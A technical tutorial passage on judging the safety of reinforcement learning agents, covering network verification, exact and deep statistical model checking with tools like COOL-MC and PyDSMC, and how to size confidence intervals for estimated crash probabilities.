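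A limit on expected cost works only if the cost matches the safety property. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a crash on step 70 has a cost of only about 0.5, so a limit of 0.05 would allow crashes at that step in 10% of runs. Li and colleagues point out that in constrained problems an unsafe event need not end the run. An expected cost of 0.1 could then mean one unsafe event in each of 10% of runs, or ten in each of 1% of runs. The expected cost also averages over starting positions, so an agent can meet the limit overall while crashing far more often from some of them.

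A training algorithm may fail to satisfy even a well-chosen constraint. It estimates the expected cost from a limited number of runs while the policy is still changing, so the estimate can have the same errors as a training curve. An engineer who needs a crash rate below 5% still has to measure the finished agent's crash rate.

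## Why a neural-network policy cannot be judged by reading it

The weights of a trained network and the rules of its environment together determine how often the agent crashes, so an engineer could in principle calculate the crash rate without simulating any runs. This is possible in practice for some agents, but it takes much more than reading the network, and the methods stop working as the environment grows.

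### What the weights show

The Racetrack network is tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. It has 5,769 parameters, counting one weight per connection and one constant term per unit: 15 × 64 + 64 = 1,024 in the first layer, 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 in the second and 64 × 9 + 9 = 585 in the last. They would all fit on about a dozen printed pages.

Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the engineer knew which units were on, meaning their sums were positive, the network would reduce to nine linear formulas that a person could read. But each on/off pattern has its own formulas, and 128 units allow up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Far fewer occur on the track, because a map such as Barto-big has only millions of states and each state produces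 one pattern. Even if a thousand states shared each pattern, the engineer would have thousands of sets of formulas to read.

No single weight stands for a driving rule such as "brake before a bend". A weight in the first layer affects one unit, which feeds all 64 units in the second layer and, through them, all nine outputs. The weight's effect on the driving depends on the other weights.

Even if an engineer could explain why the network picks an action in one state, that would not be enough to predict what thousands of such choices lead to when chance plays a part. Suppose the engineer knows that the network always brakes two cells before a wall. Whether the car crashes there still depends on how fast it arrives, which earlier decisions determine, and on whether the braking happens to take effect.

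### Watching runs and explaining decisions

The simplest check is to watch the agent drive. This requires no access to the weights and can reveal obvious faults, such as driving in circles. But the faster driver in the earlier example, which crashes in 11.7% of its runs, has a 29% chance of completing ten runs without a crash. Watching also doesn't show why the agent made a decision. If the car slows before a bend, the network may be responding to the distance to the wall or to the car's coordinates, since it receives both.

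Saliency methods measure how strongly a network's output responds to a small change in each input. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, applied one to a network that plans the upkeep of three bridges over 20 years. Every year, the network receives each bridge's condition on a scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), the remaining budget and the date. It then selects no action, minor repairs, major repairs or replacement for each bridge. On average over 22,394 states, the output responded more than twice as strongly to the condition of bridge 1 as to that of bridge 3, which Gross describes as a bias towards bridge 1.

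A network can respond strongly to an input whose exact value matters little for safety. When Gross gave the network one of three coarse values for bridge 1's condition instead of the exact value, the probability that any bridge would fail within 20 years changed only from 3.547% to 3.542%. A saliency ranking also depends on how the inputs are scaled, because one step covers a small part of a year counter's range but the whole range of a yes-or-no input.

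Explanations can still reveal what outcomes do not. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) examines a network that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the simulation, survival ranges from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.5% under the best, and the trained network matches the best. The paper shuffles the values of one input at a time and records how much the network's choices change. Of the 47 inputs, the fluid given in the previous four hours had the largest effect on its choices in 93.4% of states. Removing that input also reduced survival more than removing any other.

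The paper suggests that the network may mostly continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. If so, it could fail for patients whose earlier doses are a poor guide to how ill they are. The paper doesn't test the network on such patients, so this failure is only a possibility to test for. An engineer who had only the survival rate would have had no reason to run that test.

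### Proofs about single decisions

A verifier can check every input in a region at once. The engineer supplies the network's weights, a range for each input and a condition on the output. For Racetrack, the ranges could describe all cars that are moving right and have a wall within two cells to their right, and the condition could be that the network never accelerates to the right. The verifier then proves the condition for all these inputs, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

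Interval analysis can do this by passing ranges instead of single numbers through the network. If a unit computes 2a − b, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the sum lies between −1 and 2 and the unit's output lies between 0 and 2. Repeating this for every unit gives each of the nine outputs a range that is certain to contain its true values. The condition holds if some other action's range lies entirely above the ranges of all three rightward accelerations.

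The ranges are often too wide to settle the question, because the calculation treats related values as independent. If two units always have the same output, between 0 and 2, their difference is always 0, but interval analysis gives a range of −2 to 2. The verifier can split the problem into one case where a unit is on and another where it is off, and calculate tighter ranges for each. Other verifiers write the network as exact equations and give them to a solver, which also has to search through on/off cases. In the worst case, every additional unit doubles the number of cases, although many units stay on or stay off throughout a small region.

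*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that scaling to large and complex models remains a problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks that researchers now try to verify in an annual competition. They range from 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. One long-standing test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Verifying one property originally took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, the competition allowed 116 seconds per property. The Racetrack network has fewer neurons, so it should be possible to answer many questions about its individual decisions.

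The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the size of the input region matters too. Some of the VGG-16 tasks change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers in that test, a more complicated type of image network, had only two or three layers, and each input value could vary by just 1/255.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and one of its tests contains hidden counterexamples to catch tools that claim false proofs. As Ladner and colleagues point out, many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers when they run a network, and this rounding can change the answer in borderline cases.

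Proving that each of an agent's decisions obeys a rule does not establish how often the agent will crash. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, note that most work on network verification covers single network calls, as in image classification. They also describe Corsi and colleagues' method for calculating what share of the possible inputs violates a rule. This share is more informative than a yes or no, but it isn't a failure rate either. If 1% of inputs violate the rule, the agent might encounter one of them in every run or never.

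### From single decisions to whole runs

Sometimes a proof about one step is enough to cover a whole run. One of the competition's smallest networks, with 275 parameters, comes from such a test with a simulated drone. The test's designers trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state. If every step lowers that number, the drone can't drift away from its target, however long it flies. A verifier can check this one step at a time. However, the designers have to find a suitable function first, and the proof applies only to their model of the drone's flight, which is itself a neural network.

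On Racetrack, almost no useful driver could pass a test that required it never to crash. Each acceleration fails with probability 0.2, so five in a row fail with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A car whose accelerations keep failing travels in a straight line until it reaches a wall or the goal. Any driver that has to turn a corner can therefore crash, and the engineer needs to know how likely a crash is.

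Some methods analyse whole runs by grouping similar states. Vinzent and colleagues, whose work Mazouni and colleagues review, define the groups using yes-or-no conditions, which for Racetrack might include "the speed is above 3". If the agent can't reach any group that contains an unsafe state, it is safe. The user has to provide the conditions, the network's weights and a formal model of the environment. Grouping can also cause false alarms, since the agent may be able to reach a group without reaching the unsafe states in it. Bacci and Parker have extended this approach to probabilities and continuous states, but Gross and Spieker argue that such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

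An engineer can also replace the network with something easier to check, such as a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of questions like whether the nearest wall is less than four cells away. The engineer records the network's choices in many states, fits a tree to them and analyses the tree. Gros and colleagues mention earlier work that extracts a tree from a network and applies model checking to it.

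Any proof then applies to the tree, which may differ from the network. If the two agree on 99% of decisions and their disagreements are independent, the probability that they agree throughout a 40-step drive is only 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The engineer can avoid this problem by deploying the tree instead of the network, if the tree drives well enough. But an accurate tree may be too large to read. For example, if each test uses only one input, no single test can check whether the speed exceeds the distance to the wall, so the tree needs separate branches for different speeds.

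### Calculating the exact probability

Exact probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an event over all the runs an agent could produce. One tool for this is COOL-MC, which Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, built on top of Storm, an existing program for checking probabilistic models. (Dennis Gross, who developed the tool with them, is a different researcher from Timo Gros, who works on Racetrack.)

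The engineer supplies the trained policy, a complete model of the environment as an MDP, and a property in a formal notation. Starting from the initial state, COOL-MC asks the network for its action and adds every state that could come next, along with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left. The result is the part of the induced Markov chain that the agent can reach. Storm then solves the equations

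x(s) = Σ T(s, π(s))(s′) x(s′),

where x(s) is the probability of eventually failing from state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of x is 1 in failed states and 0 in states from which failure is impossible.

Gross illustrates the models with an example. One possible first action leads to the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a second state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.8. A policy that chooses this action succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Another possible first action leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to a dead end, so a policy that chooses it succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

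COOL-MC only needs the network's choices, so it works for any number of layers and neurons. It can also check properties that depend on the order of events. In Freeway, where the reward does not depend on whether the chicken turns back, Gross and Spieker found that their agent always returns to its starting position after entering the road.

The bridge network is much larger than the Racetrack one, with four hidden layers of 512 units each. The full model of the bridges has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions. To calculate the probability of a failure, COOL-MC had to build only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and the whole calculation took 51.1 seconds. Gross checked four events:

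| Event within 20 years | Probability | States built | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 27,856 | 51.1 s |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 11.91% | 13,766 | 20.1 s |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 36.16% | 5,174 | 6.5 s |
| The budget runs out | 0.000117% | 27,033 | 56.6 s |

Gross also checked the full model and found that the lowest achievable probability of each event is zero. The 3.55% failure rate is therefore a weakness of the trained policy, not an unavoidable result of decay. Simulating the policy could have estimated the 3.55% well but would not have shown that a better policy exists.

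The last row shows another advantage of exact checking over sampling. The budget runs out about once in 855,000 runs, so an engineer who simulated 10,000 runs would have a 99% chance of never seeing it. Exact checking includes every possible run, however rare, so its result has no sampling error.

However, the result is exact only for the model. Gross warns that the deterioration rates are artificial, so the figures should not be read as failure rates for real bridges. The model also replaces any plan that exceeds the budget with doing nothing. If a real maintenance system handled such plans differently, the probabilities could change.

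The results can also change with how the agent picks its actions. Gross and Spieker tested an agent on a simplified version of Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a wall and avoids falling objects. If the agent always takes its most probable action, it never collides with an object. If it draws actions at random from its own probabilities, it is certain to collide eventually, because the check has no time limit and even a small recurring risk is enough. Random choices also lead to five times as many states, which increased the calculation time from 146 to 1,313 seconds.

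Exact checking becomes impractical when there are too many states or transitions. In the Avoidance task, Gross and Spieker's random policy could reach only 15,625 states, but these had 892,165 transitions and the calculation took 1,325 seconds. In Racetrack, Gros and colleagues divided each cell of the Barto-big map into 25, which increased the model to almost 150 million states. They report that each call to the network takes 1 to 4 milliseconds, so calling it once per state in sequence would take between about two days and a week. Checking a particular driver could take less time, because it reaches only some of these states and several computers could share the work. But adding a second car would roughly square the number of states, giving trillions even on the original map.

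COOL-MC cannot list the states of a robot such as Half Cheetah, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. It also requires a policy without memory, so it can't directly check an agent whose choices depend on what happened earlier in the run. Statistical model checking can handle much larger environments because it simulates runs without storing every state, but it produces an estimate instead of an exact probability.

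## How deep statistical model checking works, step by step

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an outcome by simulating many runs and counting how many end that way. If 214 out of 1,000 runs end in a crash, the estimated crash probability is 21.4%. The simulation can't continue past a decision without a rule for choosing an action. Earlier tools often picked actions uniformly at random, which reveals little about a trained agent. Gros and colleagues report that random driving on Racetrack reaches the goal less than 10% of the time unless the car starts directly at the goal line.

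In 2020, Timo Gros, Holger Hermanns, Jörg Hoffmann, Michaela Klauck and Marcel Steinmetz proposed letting the trained network make the choices. They called the method deep statistical model checking (DSMC), and in 2022 they published a longer account with more experiments.

### The procedure

For Racetrack, the method works as follows:

1. Fix the network's weights, so that no further learning takes place.
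2. Take an MDP that models the task, and choose a property to measure.
3. Put the car in its starting state.
4. Give the current state to the network, which returns an action.
5. Draw the next state at random, using the probabilities that the MDP assigns to that action.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the car reaches the goal, crashes or reaches the step limit.
7. Give the run a score of 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not.
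8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 many times, then return the average score with a statement about its possible error.

Gros and colleagues chose the number of runs so that each estimate had less than a 5% chance of being wrong by more than one percentage point.

The procedure uses only the actions the network returns and never examines its weights, so any program that returns an action for each state can take the network's place. Gros and colleagues, for example, also tested a short hand-written driver that brakes when a wall is near and otherwise accelerates towards the goal.

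Step 4 can require converting the state into the network's input format. A Racetrack state contains the car's position and velocity, but the network takes 15 inputs, so the program must calculate the distances to the walls and the goal before each call. A network that drives from camera images would need a function that turns each state into an image. Gros and colleagues leave that case to future work.

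### One run by hand

A hypothetical track is 11 cells long and 3 cells high, with x from 0 to 10 and y from 0 to 2. The goal fills the last column, where x = 10, and the only wall cell is at (6, 0). The car starts at rest at (0, 0). At each step, the simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the acceleration fails if the number is above 0.8.

| Step | Position | Velocity | Network's action | Random number | New velocity | New position |
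|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.35 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.91 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.62 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.17 | (3, 1) | (7, 1) |
| 5 | (7, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.48 | (3, 1) | (10, 2) |

The acceleration fails on step 2, so the car keeps its old velocity. On step 4 it moves three cells across and one up. The model checks three points along this path and rounds each to the nearest cell, which gives (5, 0), (6, 1) and (7, 1). The car therefore passes just above the wall. On step 5 it lands on a goal cell, and the run ends.

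If the acceleration had failed on step 4 instead, the car would have kept its velocity of (2, 0), landed on the wall at (6, 0) and crashed.

The exact rules also matter at the goal. In Gros and colleagues' model, the collision check first tests whether the car's destination is on the map. A car that left (7, 1) with velocity (4, 1) would land at (11, 2), which is off the map, so the run would count as a crash even though the car crossed the goal column on the way.

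The probability of the run in the table is the product of its step probabilities, 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1, or about 10%. The last factor is 1 because the action (0, 0) leaves the velocity unchanged whether or not it takes effect. DSMC's random draws follow the model's probabilities, so the run appears in about a tenth of the simulations without DSMC ever calculating this product.

### Objectives as formulas

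To score a run, the engineer needs a precise statement of what counts as success or failure. Gros and colleagues write such statements in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events in a run. They use two formulas:

- ♦crashed, or "eventually crashed", is true if the car crashes at any point in the run.
- ¬crashed U goal, or "not crashed until goal", is true if the car reaches the goal and has not crashed before then.

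The symbol ¬ means "not", and U means "until". An "until" formula is true only if its second part eventually becomes true. A car that stands still forever satisfies a requirement not to crash, but it fails "not crashed until goal" because it never reaches the goal.

The example run, the version with a failure on step 4, and a run in which the car never moves get these scores:

| Property | Example run | Failure on step 4 | Car never moves |
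|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually crashed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not crashed until goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not crashed until goal, within 4 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who measures both the crash probability and the goal probability can spot an agent that often stands still, because the two add up to much less than 1. In the PyDSMC paper, Gros and colleagues evaluated an agent on an extended version of Racetrack with randomly generated tracks. It reached the goal in 84% of runs and crashed into a wall in 8%. The remaining 8% or so did neither, and most of those runs probably reached the 100-step limit.

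In Racetrack, a crash ends the run, so a car that reaches the goal cannot have crashed, and the formula could be simplified to ♦goal. The "not crashed" condition matters in models where a run continues after a collision, such as a model of a robot that can bump into a table and keep moving.

A step bound adds a deadline to the formula. For example, ¬crashed U[0,30] goal is true if the car reaches the goal within 30 steps without crashing. In the earlier example of two drivers with equal expected returns, the cautious one always arrives on step 40, while the faster one arrives on step 20 in 88.3% of its runs and crashes on step 10 in the rest. The cautious driver does better without a deadline because it satisfies the formula in 100% of its runs. A 30-step deadline reduces that to 0% and leaves the faster driver's 88.3% unchanged.

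An engineer may also want to know the expected number of steps to the goal. Each run then contributes a number instead of a 0 or 1. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) uses the standard definition, which makes the expected total infinite if the agent has any chance of missing the goal. The faster driver sometimes crashes, so its expected number of steps is infinite. Its successful runs take 20 steps, and its average run, including crashes, takes 0.883 × 20 + 0.117 × 10, or about 18.8 steps. PyDSMC's built-in measure of run length would give this average, because it counts steps until a run ends for any reason.

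The word "eventually" sets no time limit, but every simulated run has to stop at some point. Suppose a driver circles the track indefinitely, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing on each step. It is certain to crash eventually, but only about 9.5% of its simulated runs would include the crash within the 10,000-step limit that Gros and colleagues set. For agents that neither finish nor fail quickly, the estimate describes only what happens within the step limit.

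### When the network picks a forbidden action

Some tasks allow different actions in different states. An MDP specifies the set A(s) of actions allowed in each state s and gives transition probabilities only for those actions. A neural network has one output for every action, so it can give the highest rating to a forbidden one. If that happens, the MDP has no transition probabilities for drawing the next state, and Gros and colleagues call the current state stalled.

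They deal with this by adding a new state, ‡, to the model. A run that stalls moves to ‡ and stays there. For a network that picks action π(s) in state s, the induced Markov chain therefore has the following transitions:

- If π(s) is in A(s), the chain moves to each next state s′ with probability T(s, π(s))(s′).
- Otherwise, it moves to ‡ with probability 1.

A stalled run never reaches the goal, so it fails the property "not crashed until goal", but it does not count as a crash. An engineer can also measure the probability of stalling directly.

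An easy alternative is to take the highest-rated action among those allowed. Gros and colleagues decided against this because they wanted to assess the network itself, and they regard choosing a forbidden action as a sign of poor quality. Under the alternative, an agent that often picked forbidden actions could get the same score as one that never did. In the bridge example, the model replaced every unaffordable maintenance plan with doing nothing, so the failure probabilities alone do not show how often the network chose such a plan.

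The repair would make sense if the deployed system used the same filter. The agent would then consist of the network and the filter, and an evaluation without the filter would count failures that could not happen in use.

Training a network that never picks a forbidden action would be better still, but Gros and colleagues write that it is unclear how to guarantee this. Even for simple linear classifiers, the necessary constraints make the optimization problem non-convex, so a training algorithm can get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

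The Racetrack agents cannot stall, because all nine accelerations are available as long as the car is driving. In a version that restricts velocities to between 0 and 4, like the one in Mukund's exercise, a network that chose to brake a stationary car would stall if the model ruled out accelerations that broke the limit.

### Memory and the best possible agent

An exact model checker has to store data for every state it explores. The largest Racetrack model that Gros and colleagues used has almost 150 million states, so storing one 8-byte number per state takes about 1.2 gigabytes. Each state also has up to 17 transitions, two for each of the eight accelerations that change the velocity and one for the action that leaves it unchanged.

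DSMC only needs to store the current state, the network, the rules of the model and a running count of the results. Each new state overwrites the previous one. A Racetrack state consists of four integers and two yes-or-no values, which record whether the car has crashed and whether it has reached the goal. The integers may be bigger on a larger track, but the state still has only six values. Longer runs take more time, but several processors can share the work because the runs are independent.

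The formal model can also be analyzed without the network. It is then the original MDP with all its choices, and an exact checker can calculate the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve. Gros and colleagues do this with mcsta, which is from the same collection of tools as their statistical model checker.

A basic method for this calculation is value iteration. It gives every goal state a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0, then repeatedly updates the states that are not final:

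V(s) ← max Σ T(s, a)(s′) V(s′),

where the maximum is over the allowed actions a and the sum is over the possible next states s′. The values rise towards the best achievable probabilities, and the program stops when no value changes by more than a chosen amount.

This stopping rule can end the calculation far from the true value. Suppose that in some state the agent stays put with probability 0.999, reaches the goal with probability 0.0005 and gets stuck forever with probability 0.0005. Its true chance of reaching the goal is 50%. The first update raises the value from 0 to 0.0005, so a program that stops when the change is below 0.001 would report 0.05%. Klauck notes that such errors occur only in very specific cases. Safer methods also calculate an upper bound and stop when the two bounds are close. *Optimistic Value Iteration* describes three methods of this kind in mcsta.

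The best achievable value helps an engineer interpret a poor result. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 60% of its runs from a certain cell. If the best possible driver would reach it in 62%, the failures are mostly due to the track and more training could gain very little, whereas if that figure were 98%, they would be mostly due to the agent. Even then, the training algorithm may still have worked well, since it maximized a discounted return rather than the probability of reaching the goal.

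An agent's estimated value can be slightly above the best achievable value. For example, if the best value is 90% and the agent achieves it, an estimate of 90.5% is within a tolerance of one percentage point.

The comparison is usually possible only for models of moderate size, because the exact checker must handle all the states that DSMC avoids storing. Klauck's checker, Modysh, can handle some larger models by using search methods from automated planning to explore only the relevant part. One of her tests was a version of the dining philosophers, a standard problem about processes that compete for shared resources. With 100 philosophers, the model has around 10⁹⁹ states, and Modysh needed to visit only a few thousand. The models with such large reductions consisted of many similar processes running side by side, so Modysh may not achieve similar reductions for a road full of obstacles.

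### What the tools require

Three tools carry out DSMC, and they differ mainly in the model they need:

| Tool | Model of the environment | Property | Best achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| modes | Formal model, such as a JANI file | Temporal-logic formula | Yes, if an exact checker can handle the model |
| MoGym | JANI file | Formula for reaching a goal while avoiding failures | Yes, if an exact checker can handle the model |
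| PyDSMC | Any simulator with the Gymnasium interface | Python function applied to a run | No |

Gros and colleagues extended the statistical model checker modes for their Racetrack experiments. Whenever the car needs an action, modes sends the current state to the network and continues with the action the network returns. The Racetrack model is written in JANI, a file format for formal models that several model checkers can read, including modes, mcsta and Storm. The model describes the track as a grid of cells, and the files for different tracks differ only in this grid.

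An agent trained elsewhere may have learned under slightly different rules from those in the JANI file. MoGym avoids this by using the same file for training and evaluation. It derives the training rewards from the property. According to the documentation of Momba, the Python library MoGym is built on, the default rewards are +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a dead end or a forbidden action, and 0 for any other step.

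MoGym assumes that the agent controls one component of the model. If other components also have open choices, such as how a second car moves, MoGym makes those choices uniformly at random and warns the user. The resulting crash probability applies when the second car moves randomly. The probability could be much higher or lower with a hostile driver or a more typical one.

Availability has been another obstacle. According to Momba's documentation from around 2022, modes is not open source and its official version did not yet include the DSMC extension, so users had to download a separate build.

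Most reinforcement learning environments have no formal model. Atari games and simulated robots are ordinary programs that developers connect to agents through the Gymnasium interface. Its "reset" function starts a new run, and its "step" function carries out an action and returns an observation, a reward and two signals for whether the run has ended. PyDSMC needs only these two functions, so unlike COOL-MC, it can evaluate a simulated robot like Half Cheetah. PyDSMC is open source, and its current version, 0.3.9, dates from July 2026.

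### What a simulator cannot provide

A simulator produces the next state but not its probability, which an exact checker needs. The engineer can estimate how often the agent reaches the goal but cannot calculate the best achievable probability of reaching it. Nor can the engineer exactly check very rare events, such as the budget running out in the bridge example.

Choosing the starting state can also be harder in a Gymnasium environment than in a formal model. In a formal model, the engineer can place the car in any cell, which is how Gros and colleagues mapped crash probabilities across each track. A Gymnasium environment sets its own starting state when it resets, so the engineer may have to change the simulator's code to test a particular situation.

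Forbidden actions can also go unnoticed. Many designers would have a simulator ignore an action that makes no sense. Unless the simulator also reports the problem, the run continues as if the agent had chosen to do nothing, and PyDSMC cannot record a stall.

The property is another source of error. A Python function can measure almost anything about a run, including quantities that are awkward to write as a formula. One function in the PyDSMC paper measures how long an agent plays the Atari game Breakout before losing its first life. But the function can use only what the simulator returns, and the programmer has to work out how the event of interest appears in that data.

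In the PyDSMC documentation, Gros and colleagues give an example property that detects a crash by checking whether the last reward of a run equals −100. This works as long as crashes, and nothing else, produce that reward. If a designer later adds a penalty of 1 per step, a crash will produce −101 and the estimated crash probability will drop to 0, although the agent drives exactly as before. Turning every negative reward into −1, as Mnih and colleagues did in training, would have the same effect. The confidence interval would not reveal the mistake, since it describes only the precision of the estimate for whatever the property measures. In JANI, the crash property refers to a variable that records whether the car has crashed, so changing the rewards does not affect it.

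The documentation contains an error of this sort. It describes kappa = 0.05 as the probability that the true mean lies within the interval, but the paper defines kappa as the tolerated probability that the mean lies outside it. A user who followed this description and entered 0.95 to get more certainty would get an interval with only 5% confidence.

A simulator's rules are also harder to inspect than a formal model's, because they are part of a program that may include a whole physics engine. If the program contains a mistake, the agent can learn to exploit it during training, and an evaluation in the same simulator will count the result as a success. Several tools can analyse the same formal model file, but the model can still be wrong. The earlier Racetrack models that barely checked steep moves for walls were formal models, and a statistical model checker would have accurately estimated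 the crash probability under their faulty rules.

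## How many runs are needed, and what the guarantee says

An estimate of 21.4%, from 214 crashes in 1,000 drives, is probably close to the agent's true crash probability, but another 1,000 drives might give 19.8% or 23.1%. A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate, and its width depends largely on the number of runs.

### What a 95% interval promises

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the results of simulated runs. If an engineer repeated the whole evaluation many times with new runs, at least 95% of the ranges should contain the true value. The significance level κ is the tolerated share of ranges that miss it, here 5%. The error bound ε is half the width of the range.

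The guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any single result. Once the procedure has returned a range of 18.9% to 24.1%, the true crash probability is either inside or outside that range, and the engineer cannot tell which. The guarantee also does not limit how far off the range is when it misses. More runs can make a miss less likely but never impossible. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die that shows the same face a million times in a row, which could happen with a fair die through extremely bad luck.

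The interval also describes the mean return, not individual runs. For the Half Cheetah agent, it extends only about 50 points to either side of the mean, and returns vary so much that most single runs fall outside it.

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. A method is sound if its coverage is at least 1 − κ for every distribution it is meant for. Many popular methods are not sound. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, point out that several common intervals for a probability reach 95% coverage only on average over all possible values of that probability. An engineer's agent has one crash probability, and coverage for that value may be much lower.

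### Deriving the number of runs

Score each run X_i as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, let p be the true crash probability, and let p̂ be the share of crashes in n independent runs. For any λ > 0,

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) × E[e^(λ(X_1−p))] × … × E[e^(λ(X_n−p))].

Each expectation is at most e^(λ²/8), because the scores lie between 0 and 1. The whole bound is therefore e^(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality. The version for probabilities is also called the Okamoto bound, after the statistician who proved it in 1959.

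The estimate can be too low as well as too high, so the total error probability is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to κ or less and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Other choices give:

| Error bound ε | κ = 5% | κ = 1% | κ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |
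| 0.1 percentage points | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 | 3,800,452 |

The number of runs needed depends much more on precision than on confidence. An error bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, while cutting the tolerated error probability from 5% to 0.1% only about doubles the number.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, so a track with 150 million states needs no more runs than one with a thousand. It also doesn't depend on the true crash probability, p, so the guarantee holds for every agent, but most agents need fewer runs than the formula requires. With 18,445 runs and a p of 50%, the chance of an error above one percentage point is about 0.7%. With a p of 10%, it is below one in 100,000.

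### Three intervals for a probability

The textbook method is the normal interval,

p̂ ± z × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the results and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent runs approximately follows a normal distribution. Student's-t intervals replace z with a slightly larger number that depends on n. The difference matters for five runs, where the number is 2.78, but hardly at all for 1,000.

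The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of crashes. Suppose x of n runs crash. The upper limit is the crash probability at which x or fewer crashes would have a probability of exactly κ/2, and the lower limit is the one at which x or more crashes would. In terms of the beta distribution, the interval is

[B(κ/2; x, n − x + 1), B(1 − κ/2; x + 1, n − x)],

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies. When no run crashes, the lower limit is 0, and when every run crashes, the upper limit is 1. Clopper–Pearson intervals are sound for every p.

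The three methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | 214 crashes in 1,000 runs | 0 crashes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18.9% to 23.9% | 0% to 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 18.9% to 24.1% | 0% to 0.37% |
| Okamoto | 17.1% to 25.7% | 0% to 4.3% |

For a common event, the Clopper–Pearson interval is almost as narrow as the normal one. The number of runs is also easy to plan, because Meggendorfer and colleagues showed that the interval requires the most runs when half of them succeed. Budde and colleagues calculate from this worst case that 9,701 runs always suffice for ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, about half the Okamoto figure. The normal interval would require 9,604 runs in the same worst case, so soundness takes only about 100 more.

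Planning for the worst case adds more runs when the agent rarely crashes. At a crash probability of 10%, the normal interval would be narrow enough after about 3,460 runs, but an engineer who plans for the worst case still simulates 9,701. In experiments with PyDSMC, Gros and colleagues found that Clopper–Pearson needed around twice as many runs as the normal interval.

### When no run fails

If 1,000 runs end without a crash, every result is 0, so the standard deviation is 0 and the normal interval is [0, 0]. Taken literally, this interval excludes even a crash probability of one in a million, which 1,000 runs are too few to rule out. Student's t intervals have the same flaw.

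The Clopper–Pearson limit follows from the probability of a clean record. An agent with crash probability p completes n runs without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to κ/2 and solving gives

upper limit = 1 − (κ/2)^(1/n),

which for n = 1,000 and κ = 0.05 is 1 − 0.025^(0.001), or about 0.37%. If the engineer only wants an upper limit, all of κ can go to that side, and the result is about 0.30%. This is the "rule of three": after n clean runs, the one-sided 95% limit is roughly 3/n. To push the two-sided limit below 0.1%, the engineer needs 3,688 clean runs, and for 0.01% about 36,900.

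Suppose an agent crashes in 0.1% of its runs. It has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a crash, and each time it does, the normal 95% interval for its crash rate is [0, 0], which misses the true value. The interval's actual coverage is therefore only about 63%.

For the Minigrid agent, Gros and colleagues print an interval of this kind: a collision probability of 0.0 with a normal interval of [0.0; 0.0]. They report convergence after 1,000 runs. The table is rounded, apparently to two decimals, so the true values need not be exactly zero. The interval is also based on many more than 1,000 runs, because PyDSMC measured all properties on the same runs and the return took 249,000 to converge. The width of the printed interval for run length confirms this, since it matches about 246,000 runs.

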